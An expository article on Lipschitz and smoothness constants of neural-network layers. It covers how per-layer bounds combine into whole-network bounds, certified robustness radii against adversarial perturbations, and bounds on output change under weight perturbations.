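# Lipschitz and smoothness constants of neural-network layers, and how they combine into bounds for whole models

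## What Lipschitz and smoothness constants measure

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, such as the pixel values of a photograph into a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. It works in stages called layers, most of which multiply their input by a table of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The Lipschitz constant of a function, written ℓ, is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. The smoothness constant, written L, is the most the function's derivative can change per unit of change in the input, so it limits how sharply the function can bend.

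Both constants are fairly easy to compute, or at least bound, for a single layer but hard to compute for a whole network, so most work bounds each layer separately and then combines the bounds. A bound on ℓ can guarantee that no small perturbation of an input changes a classifier's answer, and a bound on L can guarantee that a training step of a given size reduces the network's error on its training examples.

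### Norms and the Lipschitz constant

A norm measures how far an output moves. It assigns every vector x (a list of numbers) a length ‖x‖. Only the zero vector has length zero, multiplying a vector by a number multiplies its length by that number's absolute value, and ‖x + y‖ is at most ‖x‖ + ‖y‖. The distance between x and y is ‖x − y‖. The Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is the ordinary length of geometry. It is the p = 2 case of the p-norms, (Σ|xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). The p = 1 norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values, and the p = ∞ norm is the largest absolute value.

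Two matrix norms recur in work on neural networks. The spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix W can stretch a vector's Euclidean length, and it equals the largest singular value of W. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is the Euclidean length of the matrix written as one long vector. It is never smaller than the spectral norm and can be much larger. For example, the 100-by-100 identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 10.

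The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number ℓ for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ ℓ ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y. The two sides of the inequality may use different norms, a case for which Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey of the field, write the constant with both norms attached. The choice can change the number enormously. Take the function that adds up the 3,072 values of a small colour image, 32 pixels by 32 in three colours. If the Euclidean norm measures changes to the image, ℓ is √3072, or about 55. If the 1-norm measures them, ℓ is 1. If the largest single change measures them, ℓ is 3,072, because shifting every value by 0.01 shifts the sum by about 31. A bare claim that some function has "ℓ = 1" therefore means little. Where authors name no norm, they usually have the Euclidean one in mind.

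The German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz wrote down the inequality in 1864 while studying when Fourier series converge (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*). His version allowed a power of the distance on the right-hand side, and the modern condition is the case where that power is 1. About a decade later he used it to give conditions under which a differential equation has exactly one solution. Continuity alone doesn't guarantee this. For example, √x is continuous, but the equation x′ = √x, started at zero, has both x = 0 and x = t²/4 as solutions. The slope of √x grows without bound near zero, so no finite ℓ satisfies the inequality there.

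### Derivatives and the smoothness constant

For a differentiable function, ℓ has a second description that is often easier to compute. The derivative of a function with many inputs and outputs is a matrix, the Jacobian, which holds the rate of change of each output with respect to each input. Its spectral norm at a point x is the largest factor by which the function stretches a tiny displacement from x. On a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, ℓ equals the largest value of this norm, or its smallest upper bound if it has no largest value. Roulet and Harchaoui (2020), in *An Elementary Approach to Convergence Guarantees of Optimization Algorithms for Deep Networks*, prove this by adding up the changes in the output along the straight line from x to y. Each small step changes the output by at most ℓ times the length of the step, so the total change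 is at most ℓ times the distance from x to y. No smaller constant works, because some tiny displacements are stretched by a factor equal to ℓ or arbitrarily close to it.

The smoothness constant L is the Lipschitz constant of the derivative, the smallest number for which

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

holds for all x and y, where ∇f is the derivative of f. By the same walking argument, L equals the largest norm of the second derivative wherever that exists. For a function with one output, such as the loss (the single number that measures a network's error in training), the second derivative is a matrix called the Hessian, and its spectral norm is the strongest curvature in any direction. For a function with several outputs it is a three-way array of numbers, with a norm of its own that plays the same part.

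The function f(x) = x² has Lipschitz constant ℓ = 2r on the interval [−r, r], because its derivative, 2x, has absolute value at most 2r there. The definition gives the same value, since x² − y² = (x + y)(x − y) and |x + y| is at most 2r. The second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the smoothness constant is L = 2 for every r. Because ℓ grows with r, no finite ℓ works on the whole real line, although L = 2 does. For example, changing x by 0.001 changes f(x) by about 2 near x = 1,000 and by about 2,000 near x = 1,000,000.

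A function can also have a finite ℓ but no finite L. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max(0, x), which many networks apply to each number in a layer's output. It has ℓ = 1, but its derivative jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so it has no finite L. Softplus, log(1 + eˣ), rounds off ReLU's corner at zero and has ℓ = 1 and L = 1/4. Its L is 1/4 because its derivative is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which has a Lipschitz constant of 1/4.

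L matters most in optimization. Gradient descent, the basis of most methods for training networks, repeatedly moves a function's arguments a short distance against its gradient, the direction of steepest increase. The gradient describes the function only near the current point, and L limits how fast the gradient changes as the point moves. Armijo (1966), in *Minimization of Functions Having Lipschitz Continuous First Partial Derivatives*, proved that if the gradient has Lipschitz constant L, then steps of 1/(2L) times the gradient lead to the minimum, provided the gradient approaches zero only near a single minimizing point. Goldstein's 1962 theorem had required a bounded region, a second derivative and a known bound on its norm. Armijo replaced these conditions with the Lipschitz inequality for the gradient. He also gave a version of the method that works when L is unknown, by halving a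 trial step until the function decreases enough.

### Layers as linear and bilinear maps

A map f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and f(cx) = c·f(x) for all x and y and any number c. Multiplication by a fixed matrix, x ↦ Wx, is the standard example. A bilinear map takes two arguments and is linear in each while the other stays fixed. If the matrix is also an argument, the map (W, x) ↦ Wx is bilinear. It is not linear in the pair (W, x), because doubling both W and x multiplies the result by four.

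In a fully connected layer, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant, the bias, so the layer computes Wx + b. A convolutional layer, often used for images, has far fewer weights because it moves a small block of them, called a filter, across the image and takes a weighted sum at each position. Roulet and Harchaoui write the output of filter j at position k as wⱼᵀΠₖx, where wⱼ holds the filter's weights and the matrix Πₖ picks out the k-th patch of the image x. This output is linear in the image when the filters are fixed, so the layer could be written as one very large matrix that repeats the same few weights. It is also linear in the filters when the image is fixed. Apart from the bias, both kinds of layer are therefore bilinear in the weights and the input. The bias, counted as one of the weights, adds a linear term that cancels when the outputs for two inputs are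 subtracted.

An activation function such as ReLU follows the weighted sums and is usually applied to each number separately. Without it, a stack of layers with fixed weights would reduce to one matrix multiplication and a shift. Most activation functions in use have a Lipschitz constant of 1 or close to it. Luo and colleagues list values including 1 for ReLU, softplus and the hyperbolic tangent, and about 1.1 for Swish and 1.13 for GELU, which are smooth relatives of ReLU. The activation therefore adds little to ℓ, which depends mostly on the weights.

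The smallest possible layer has one weight w and one input x, and computes wx. With w fixed, its Lipschitz constant ℓ in x is |w|, and its smoothness constant L is 0 because the slope is constant. When both w and x vary, the derivative is the pair (x, w), whose length √(x² + w²) has no upper limit, so the layer has no global ℓ. Changing (w, x) by (a, b) changes the derivative by (b, a), which has the same length, so L = 1. The function x², which is the special case w = x, also has a finite L and no global ℓ. Roulet and Harchaoui prove that bilinear maps in general have a finite L and no global ℓ, and build their bounds for whole networks on this result.

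### Changed inputs and changed weights

The output Wx can change because the input changes or because the weights change. If the input changes from x to y with the weights fixed, the output changes by at most ‖W‖‖x − y‖, so large weights make the layer sensitive to its input. If the weights change from W to V with the input fixed, the output changes by at most ‖W − V‖‖x‖, so a large input makes the layer sensitive to its weights.

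During training, the weights change while the examples stay the same. Once the network is in use, its weights are fixed and the input varies, through noise or because someone alters it on purpose. Much of the literature treats only one of these cases. *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* (Rosca, Weber and colleagues, 2020) considers only inputs, while Roulet and Harchaoui mainly study the loss as a function of the weights. A network can have a small constant in one case and a large one in the other. For example, a network whose last weight matrix is zero gives the same output for every input, so its ℓ with respect to inputs is 0. But a small change to that matrix moves the output at a rate set by the size of the vector that reaches the last layer, and that vector may be very large.

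### Exact constants, upper bounds and regions

ℓ is by definition the smallest number that satisfies its inequality. Any larger number satisfies it too, and is a Lipschitz bound. The two are easy to confuse in print. Softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities, has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 in the Euclidean norm. Luo and colleagues prove this and point out that earlier literature had given 1, and Roulet and Harchaoui use 2 in their analysis of an image classifier. All three numbers are valid bounds, but only 1/2 is the constant.

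A guarantee based on an upper bound remains true when the bound is loose, but it is weaker than it could be. Bounds usually become loose when functions are composed. Suppose one layer multiplies a vector's first entry by 10 and divides its second by 10, and the next layer undoes this. Each layer has ℓ = 10, so multiplying the two constants gives a bound of 100, but the two layers together return their input unchanged and have ℓ = 1. A numerical search for the steepest point of a function may miss that point and return a value that is too low, so its result cannot support a guarantee. It can still show that a claimed bound is wrong. Luo and colleagues ran such searches to check the constants they had derived for activation functions.

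A constant is also either global, holding for all inputs or all weights, or local, holding only on a stated set. For example, ℓ = 2r is a local constant for x² between −r and r. Some functions have only local constants. Self-attention, the central operation in the transformer networks behind today's language models, combines the parts of a text in proportions computed from the text itself, so it in effect multiplies the input by itself. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that its standard form has no global Lipschitz constant. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) showed in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that it does have local constants, and that when the inputs stay within a bounded set, ℓ grows at most in proportion to the square root of the text's length.

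A guarantee that uses a local constant also requires showing that the inputs or weights stay in the region where the constant holds. This is simple for a perturbed input, because the size of the perturbation fixes the region in advance. It is harder for training, because the weights may move a long way. Roulet and Harchaoui limit each layer's weights to a ball of chosen radius, and their algorithm moves the weights back into the ball whenever a step takes them outside. They also note an alternative for plain gradient descent. If every step lowers the loss, the constant only needs to hold at points where the loss is no higher than it was at the start, because the weights never reach any others.

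### Two senses of "smooth"

In optimization, "smooth" refers to a limit on curvature, whereas in most of mathematics it means having derivatives of every order, a difference that Chewi (2026) warns students about in a footnote in *Lectures on Optimization*. The textbook *Convex Optimization* (2014) uses the definition of L given above, calling a function β-smooth if its gradient has Lipschitz constant β. Chewi's definition limits only upward curvature. The two definitions agree for convex functions, which never curve downward, but −1000x² satisfies Chewi's with a constant of 0 although its gradient has a Lipschitz constant of 2,000. The loss of a neural network generally curves both ways, so the first definition, which limits curvature in both directions, is safer to use.

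Many papers on neural networks use "smooth" differently, to mean that ℓ is small, so the network's output changes little when its input does. Rosca and colleagues, who use the word this way themselves, call it a "broad, vague, catch all term". The title *How Smooth Is Attention?* also uses the word in this sense, since Castin and colleagues bound ℓ. Either constant can be small while the other is large. The function 1000x has no curvature, so L = 0, but it multiplies every change in x by 1,000, so ℓ = 1,000. The function sin(1000x)/1000 has ℓ = 1 and stays within 0.001 of zero, but its slope swings between −1 and 1 about 159 times per unit of x, and its L is 1,000.

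## 2013: multiplying layer constants to bound sensitivity to inputs

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing the image so little that a person could hardly see the difference. They searched for the smallest change that would move each image into a chosen wrong class, and called the altered images adversarial examples. Many of these also fooled networks that had a different design or were trained on different images, so the weakness was not specific to one set of weights.

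The same paper gives an upper bound on how sensitive a network can be to its input. A change in the input passes through each layer in turn, and no layer can enlarge it by more than a factor of that layer's Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the constants of all the layers therefore gives a Lipschitz bound for the whole network, known as the product bound. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with the first upper bound on a neural network's Lipschitz constant.

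Szegedy and colleagues computed layer bounds for AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest. The network has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The last column below gives the running product of their bounds, starting from the first layer.

| Layer | Filter size or shape | Bound on ℓ | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
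| Convolution 1 | 11×11, 3 to 96 channels | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 5×5, 96 to 256 channels | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 3×3, 256 to 384 channels | 7 | 193 |
| Convolution 4 | 3×3, 384 to 384 channels | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolution 5 | 3×3, 384 to 256 channels | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 9,216 to 4,096 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 to 4,096 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4,096 to 1,000 | 4 | 792,792 |

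With a bound of about 793,000, a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.001 could in principle move the list of 1,000 scores by as much as 793. Szegedy and colleagues noted that amplification can begin in the first layer, which fits what they had found, but they did not offer this as an explanation of adversarial examples. The bounds do not explain why one altered image fools separately trained networks. Szegedy and colleagues stressed that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, because the true constant may be much smaller, but a small enough bound rules them out. They therefore suggested adding a penalty on each layer's bound to the training objective.

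### Fully connected layers

The Lipschitz constant ℓ of a fully connected layer Wx + b is the largest value of ‖Wa‖/‖a‖ over all nonzero vectors a, called the operator norm of W. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) give its value for three norms in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*. It is the largest singular value of W for the Euclidean norm, the largest column sum of absolute values for the 1-norm, and the largest row sum of absolute values for the ∞-norm.

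For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the worst perturbation in the 1-norm changes only the second input, because the second column has the larger sum. Changing that input by 1 moves the outputs by 2 and 4, so ℓ = 6. In the ∞-norm, both inputs can change by 1 at once, which moves the outputs by up to 3 and 7, so ℓ = 7. In the Euclidean norm, ℓ is about 5.46.

Column and row sums take one pass through the weights. The largest singular value takes more work, and the usual method is power iteration. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose Wᵀ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round multiplies the part of the vector along each singular direction by the square of that singular value, so the direction of greatest stretch gradually dominates. The estimate is the factor by which W stretches the final vector.

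Gouk and colleagues point out that an unfinished run can only underestimate the norm, since a layer stretches no vector by more than its largest singular value. The method converges slowly when the two largest singular values are close. If they are 10 and 9, and the starting vector has equal parts in those two directions, the estimate after five rounds is 9.90, which is 1% too low. Across 20 such layers, the product would be about 19% too low and would no longer be a proved bound.

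*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) estimates a layer's spectral norm by replacing W with WᵀW, which squares every singular value, and repeating this a few times. It then takes the Frobenius norm and undoes the squaring with a root. Every estimate is an upper bound because the Frobenius norm is never below the spectral norm. For singular values of 10 and 9, the estimates after zero to four iterations are 13.5, 11.3, 10.5, 10.1 and 10.01.

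### Convolutions

A convolution is linear too, so its Euclidean constant is also the spectral norm of a matrix, but the matrix is usually too large to write out. For example, if a layer reads 64 channels, each a 32-by-32 grid, and outputs 64 channels of the same size, its matrix has 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns, or over four billion entries.

The 1-norm and ∞-norm remain easy to compute. If the filter wraps around the edges of the grid, each row and column of a single filter's matrix contains every weight once, so both norms equal the sum of the weights' absolute values. With several channels, Gouk and colleagues add these sums over the filters that read each input channel (for the 1-norm) or feed each output channel (for the ∞-norm), then take the largest total.

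For the Euclidean norm, Szegedy and colleagues used Fourier analysis, which splits an image into waves of different frequencies. A convolution preserves each wave's frequency but changes its strength and position and mixes the channels. Waves of different frequencies are perpendicular as vectors, so the layer's greatest stretch is the greatest stretch at any single frequency. At each frequency, a small matrix describes the mixing, with a row for each output channel and a column for each input channel. If the filter moves several positions at a time (a stride greater than 1), some input frequencies become indistinguishable in the output and the matrix needs more columns. AlexNet's first layer has 3 input channels, 96 output channels and a stride of 4, so it needs a 96-by-48 matrix at each frequency.

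In *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2018), Sedghi, Gupta and Long proved that these small matrices yield all the singular values of a stride-1 layer. They computed these values with two lines of code, one to take the Fourier transform of the filters and one to find the singular values at every frequency. By their operation counts, the 64-channel layer above needs roughly 300 million steps this way, compared with 280 trillion by brute force.

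Their proof assumes that the image wraps around, so that a filter reaching past the right edge reads values from the left edge. Most practical layers surround the image with zeros instead, so the Fourier result is only an approximation. According to *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), the error can be large. The approximation can also be smaller than the true constant, which makes it invalid as an upper bound. For example, a filter that subtracts each value in a row of three from its right-hand neighbour has a constant of about 1.73 with wrap-around, but about 1.80 with a zero after the last value. Checking every possible frequency, not only those that fit a row of three, gives 2, which is a valid bound in both cases.

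Power iteration avoids the problem. Gouk and colleagues compute the product with W by applying the convolution itself, and the product with Wᵀ by applying the transposed convolution that deep-learning software provides, so the result automatically reflects the layer's actual padding and stride. Scaman and Virmaux compute WᵀWx as the gradient of ½‖f(x) − f(0)‖², so their version works for any linear layer, with or without a bias, that the software can differentiate.

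Some earlier work flattened the filters into a matrix with one row per output channel and used the spectral norm of that matrix in place of ℓ. Gouk and colleagues describe this norm as a loose upper bound, but it can be smaller than ℓ. For example, a 3×3 filter whose nine weights all equal 1/9 leaves a constant image unchanged, so its ℓ is at least 1, yet the flattened weights have norm 1/3. Multiplying the flattened norm by the filter's width, here 3, gives a valid bound because each input value enters at most nine patches, so cutting the image into patches increases Euclidean lengths by at most a factor of √9 = 3.

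The Fourier formula and power iteration remain the two most widely used estimators of a layer's norm, according to *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026). That paper divides a layer's weights by the estimate whenever it exceeds 1, and states that every layer then has ℓ ≤ 1. This is guaranteed with an exact norm, but not with the paper's five-round power iteration, which can underestimate the norm. A design in *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026) stores a layer's weights as one strength per frequency, so the largest strength is the norm and no estimate is needed.

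### Pooling, activation and normalisation

Average pooling replaces each p×p window of a grid with its mean. If the windows do not overlap, its Euclidean Lipschitz constant is 1/p. This is because raising all p² values in a window by δ changes the input by a length of pδ and the mean by δ, and no other change of that length moves the mean further. When the windows move s positions at a time (stride s), *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* (2020) gives the upper bound ⌈p/s⌉/p, where ⌈p/s⌉ is p/s rounded up. This is 1/2 for 2×2 windows at stride 2 and 2/3 for 3×3 windows at stride 2.

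Max pooling keeps the largest value in each window, and its Lipschitz constant is 1 only when the windows do not overlap. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that it never enlarges a change, and both Gouk and colleagues and Scaman and Virmaux give its constant as 1. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, proved that the constant for k×k windows at stride s is ⌈k/s⌉. AlexNet uses 3×3 windows at stride 2, so one value can be the maximum of four windows. Raising it by 0.1 then raises four outputs by 0.1 each, a change of Euclidean length 0.2. AlexNet has three such layers, and using 2 instead of 1 for each increases its product bound eightfold, to about 6.3 million, not counting its normalisation layers. Tsuzuku and colleagues had already counted how often a pooling layer reuses each input, in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018).

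An activation function that acts on each number separately and never has a slope steeper than c has a Lipschitz constant ℓ ≤ c in every p-norm. For the sigmoid, Luo and colleagues corrected an earlier value of 1 to 1/4. Using the old value multiplies a product bound by an extra factor of 4 for each sigmoid layer.

GELU's Lipschitz constant is its steepest slope, about 1.13. GELU multiplies x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal random number falls below x, so its slope is Φ(x) + xφ(x), where φ is the standard normal density. The derivative of this slope is (2 − x²)φ(x), which is zero at x = √2, where the slope peaks at 0.921 + 0.208, or about 1.129. Twelve GELU layers contribute a factor of about 4.3 to a product bound. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, remove this factor by dividing GELU by 1.1289.

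Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each feature, divides by a standard deviation and multiplies by a learned factor γ. After training, the mean and standard deviation are fixed, so the layer is linear apart from a shift. Gouk and colleagues give its ℓ as the largest ratio of |γ| to standard deviation over the features. A single feature that hardly varied in training, with γ = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, makes ℓ at least 20.

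### Rules for combining layers

Three inequalities turn layer constants into a bound for a network. Write ℓ_f and ℓ_g for the constants of two functions f and g. If g follows f, using the definition twice gives

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ ℓ_g ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ ℓ_g ℓ_f ‖x − y‖,

so constants multiply under composition. The same norm must measure the output of f and the input of g. Multiplying a 1-norm constant for one layer by a Euclidean constant for the next proves nothing.

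If f and g read the same input and the network adds their outputs, the constants add, because the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths:

‖f(x) + g(x) − f(y) − g(y)‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ + ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ (ℓ_f + ℓ_g) ‖x − y‖.

If the network concatenates the outputs of f and g, the squared Euclidean lengths of their changes add. The total squared change is at most (ℓ_f² + ℓ_g²)‖x − y‖², so the Lipschitz bound is √(ℓ_f² + ℓ_g²). Concatenating a vector with itself, for instance, has ℓ = √2. If f and g take separate parts of the input, the bound falls to the larger of ℓ_f and ℓ_g.

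Networks with many branches need all three rules at once. Scaman and Virmaux's program AutoLip goes through a network's operations in order. For each operation, it multiplies each input's bound by the most the operation can amplify a change in that input, then adds the products. For networks that add their branches, Luo and colleagues prove a bound with the same value, which multiplies the constants along each path from input to output and adds the products. They present this bound as new and describe Scaman and Virmaux's 2018 work as limited to layers in a single chain, but AutoLip accepts any graph of operations.

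Luo and colleagues also give a second version for networks that narrow to a single point between blocks. It multiplies the bounds of the blocks. If each block's bound is itself a sum over paths, this product equals the sum over all paths, because every path passes through every one of those points. The product is then quicker to compute but not tighter, although they describe it as tighter.

### Residual blocks

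Most deep networks now use residual blocks, which compute x + g(x), where g is a short stack of layers. The identity map has Lipschitz constant 1, so the sum rule bounds the block's constant by 1 + ℓ_g. If g is 1-Lipschitz (ℓ_g = 1), the bound is 2, and g(x) = x attains it. Twelve such blocks have a bound of 2¹² = 4,096, even though no g enlarges a change in its input.

The sum rule gives only an upper bound, so a residual block doesn't always expand its input, although *LipsFormer* (2023) concludes that every block strictly does. If g(x) = −x/2, for example, the block halves its input. A guarantee still has to cover the worst g, so designers have changed the block's formula. The table compares four versions across twelve blocks with 1-Lipschitz g. The last column gives the share of the input that reaches the end without passing through any g.

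| Block | Bound per block | Bound for 12 blocks | Direct share of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + g(x) | 2 | 4,096 | 100% |
| (x + g(x))/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.02% |
| (11x + g(x))/12 | 1 | 1 | 35% |
| x + g(x)/12 | 1.083 | 2.6 | 100% |

*Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) mentions halving as a workaround but drops residual connections altogether. Halving keeps the bound at 1, but after twelve blocks almost none of the input arrives directly. Newhouse and colleagues use the weighted average ((N−1)x + g(x))/N, where N is the number of blocks. Its bound is (N−1)/N + 1/N = 1, and about a third of the input still arrives directly. *LipsFormer* keeps the input at full weight and scales g by a learned factor that is small at the start of training. The last row of the table shows this design with the factor set to 1/12.

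The weighted average stays at 1 only while each g is 1-Lipschitz. If each g has a constant of 13, each of the twelve blocks has a bound of (11 + 13)/12 = 2, and the product of these bounds is 4,096 again.

### Why the product can be far too large

The product bound can be much larger than the true Lipschitz constant when one layer undoes another. For example, W₁ = diag(10, 0.1) multiplies the first entry of a vector by 10 and the second by 0.1, and W₂ = diag(0.1, 10) reverses this. Together they have a true constant of 1, but the product bound is 100. Both numbers stay the same with a ReLU between the layers.

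For an input (x₁, x₂), the first matrix gives (10x₁, 0.1x₂). ReLU replaces negative entries with zero, and the second matrix then gives (max(0, x₁), max(0, x₂)). The network therefore computes the same function as a single ReLU layer, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

The bound is loose because the two matrices stretch different directions. W₁ stretches most along the first axis, which W₂ then shrinks to a tenth. W₂ stretches most along the second axis, which W₁ has already shrunk. No perturbation gets the full stretch from both matrices, but the product of the layer constants includes both.

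Partial overlap gives an intermediate constant. Without the ReLU, the constant would be about 71 if the direction that W₂ stretches most lay at 45 degrees to the first axis, and about 17 if it lay at 80 degrees.

Scaman and Virmaux show that, in a chain of layers, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants equals the network's true constant only if the activations turn each layer's most-stretched output into the direction the next layer stretches most. An activation such as ReLU scales each entry separately, so it can do little to turn a vector. Scaman and Virmaux expect these directions to be mostly misaligned in trained networks, and from 2018 onward researchers tried to measure how much of a bound like AlexNet's 6.3 million comes from this misalignment.

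## 2017 to 2019: guarantees against changed inputs and changed weights

A classifier's prediction changes only when another class's score overtakes the highest one. The gap between the two highest scores is the margin, and a Lipschitz bound limits how much a perturbation of a given size can shrink it. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers used this to derive guarantees against changed inputs and changed weights.

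### How large a change to the input is safe

Suppose a perturbation δ changes the input of a classifier with Lipschitz constant ℓ. The list of scores then moves by a Euclidean distance of at most ℓ‖δ‖. The margin shrinks fastest if the whole movement goes into lowering the top score by some amount a and raising one rival by some amount b. Since a² + b² is at most (ℓ‖δ‖)², the sum a + b is at most √2 ℓ‖δ‖, which it reaches when a = b. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

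‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 ℓ).

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* proves this result, and the right-hand side is called the certified radius. Any proved upper bound on ℓ can replace it, though a loose bound gives a smaller radius.

With a margin of 1 and ℓ = 1, the radius is about 0.71. In a 32-by-32 colour image with values between 0 and 1, all 3,072 values can then change by 3/255 at once, which is three steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale. With ℓ = 1,000, the radius is about 0.0007. Changing one value by one step moves the image by 1/255, or about 0.004, so no other image on that scale lies within the radius.

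The factor √2 is specific to the Euclidean norm. Brau and colleagues state the result for any p-norm, with the same norm used for inputs and scores. The factor is 1 for the 1-norm and 2 for the ∞-norm, where both scores can change by the full amount.

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* also gives a sharper bound for networks that end in a fully connected layer. If v and w are the last matrix's rows for two classes, the gap between the two classes' scores changes by at most ‖v − w‖ times the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers times ‖δ‖. For the rows (10, 0) and (10, 1), ‖v − w‖ is 1, while √2 times the matrix's spectral norm is about 20, so the sharper bound gives a radius about 20 times larger.

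A certificate proves that a network's prediction stays the same within a given radius of an input, but that prediction may be wrong. For example, a network that labels every image "cat" has an infinite certified radius. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size.

The guarantee also depends on the program that computes it. If power iteration stops too early, the radius comes out too large. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference code of one certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* addresses early stopping with a formula that turns the last two steps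 of power iteration into an upper bound that holds with a certain probability. A single random starting vector can easily fail, but the chance that 128 of them all fail is below one in a trillion.

### Ordinary networks and training the constant down

Ordinary networks have Lipschitz constants so large that the guarantee is of little use. With AlexNet's product bound of 6.3 million, a margin of 10 guarantees a radius of only about 0.000001. The radius is this small partly because the bound is loose and partly because many networks really are very sensitive to small changes in their input. Brau and colleagues followed the margin of a 56-layer residual network around one small photograph and found that it fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. Even an exact value of ℓ could not have certified a larger radius there. A 1-Lipschitz network certified a radius of 0.24 for the same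 image.

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* measured both parts on a small convolutional network. After ordinary training, the median certified radius was 0.012, while an attack needed a median perturbation of 0.97 to change the prediction. Most of this gap came from the bound, which was about 40 times the steepest slope that a numerical search found.

The paper then proposed training the network for a large certified radius. The user picks a target radius c, and during training the method adds √2cℓ to every score except that of the correct class, using the current product bound for ℓ. Training can then lower the loss only by widening the margins or shrinking the bound. The median certified radius rose to 1.02, which is larger than the perturbation that typically fooled the ordinary network. The bound also became tighter, at about 1.4 times the steepest slope found.

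The radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to ℓ. Dividing every score by 1,000 divides both by 1,000, so the radius doesn't change. A penalty on the weights alone can fail for a similar reason, because batch normalisation can scale the signal back up. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* gives this as one reason why earlier penalties produced no comparable certificates on a larger network that recognised house numbers in photographs.

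On that network, the method reduced accuracy from 98.3% to 96.4%. Under an attack with perturbations of length 1, accuracy was 17.7%, compared with 2.0% for ordinary training. These two results are for a single attack, so they are not guarantees. The median certified radius was only 0.029, and raising it above 0.08 reduced accuracy to 86%. With an extremely large c, the best solution is a constant function, which is stable but useless. Later work on networks whose product bound is tight has improved the trade-off between accuracy and certified radius.

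Randomized smoothing avoids layer constants by averaging a classifier's output over random noise added to the input. Brau and colleagues explain that, after a fixed rescaling, each averaged score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any network, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A program must estimate the average by running the network on many noisy copies of each input, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

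### Changing the weights one layer at a time

*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) gives the corresponding result for weights. It considers a ReLU network with d layers, weight matrices W₁ to W_d and no biases, and an input of length at most B. It bounds how far the output can move when a matrix Uᵢ, with ‖Uᵢ‖ at most ‖Wᵢ‖/d, is added to each Wᵢ.

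One way to find out is to replace the layers one at a time, starting with the last. When the turn of layer i comes, the layers before it still have their old weights and the layers after it already have their new ones. The signal that reaches layer i has length at most B‖W₁‖⋯‖Wᵢ₋₁‖, because ReLU never lengthens a vector. Replacing Wᵢ by Wᵢ + Uᵢ changes the layer's output by at most ‖Uᵢ‖ times that length. Each later layer then enlarges the change by at most its new norm, which is at most (1 + 1/d) times its old one. Step i therefore moves the network's output by at most

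(1 + 1/d)^(d−i) · B · (‖W₁‖⋯‖W_d‖) · ‖Uᵢ‖/‖Wᵢ‖.

The first factor is always below e, about 2.718. Adding up the steps gives the lemma:

change in output ≤ e · B · (‖W₁‖⋯‖W_d‖) · (‖U₁‖/‖W₁‖ + ⋯ + ‖U_d‖/‖W_d‖).

Neyshabur and colleagues prove it by working from the first layer to the last, with the same result.

If each layer of a ten-layer network changes by 1% of its spectral norm, the relative changes add up to 0.1. For an input of length 1, if every layer has norm 1, the output moves by at most about 0.27, so any prediction with a margin above about 0.38 (√2 times 0.27) stays the same. If every layer has norm 2, the product of the norms is 1,024 and the bound on the output change rises to about 278.

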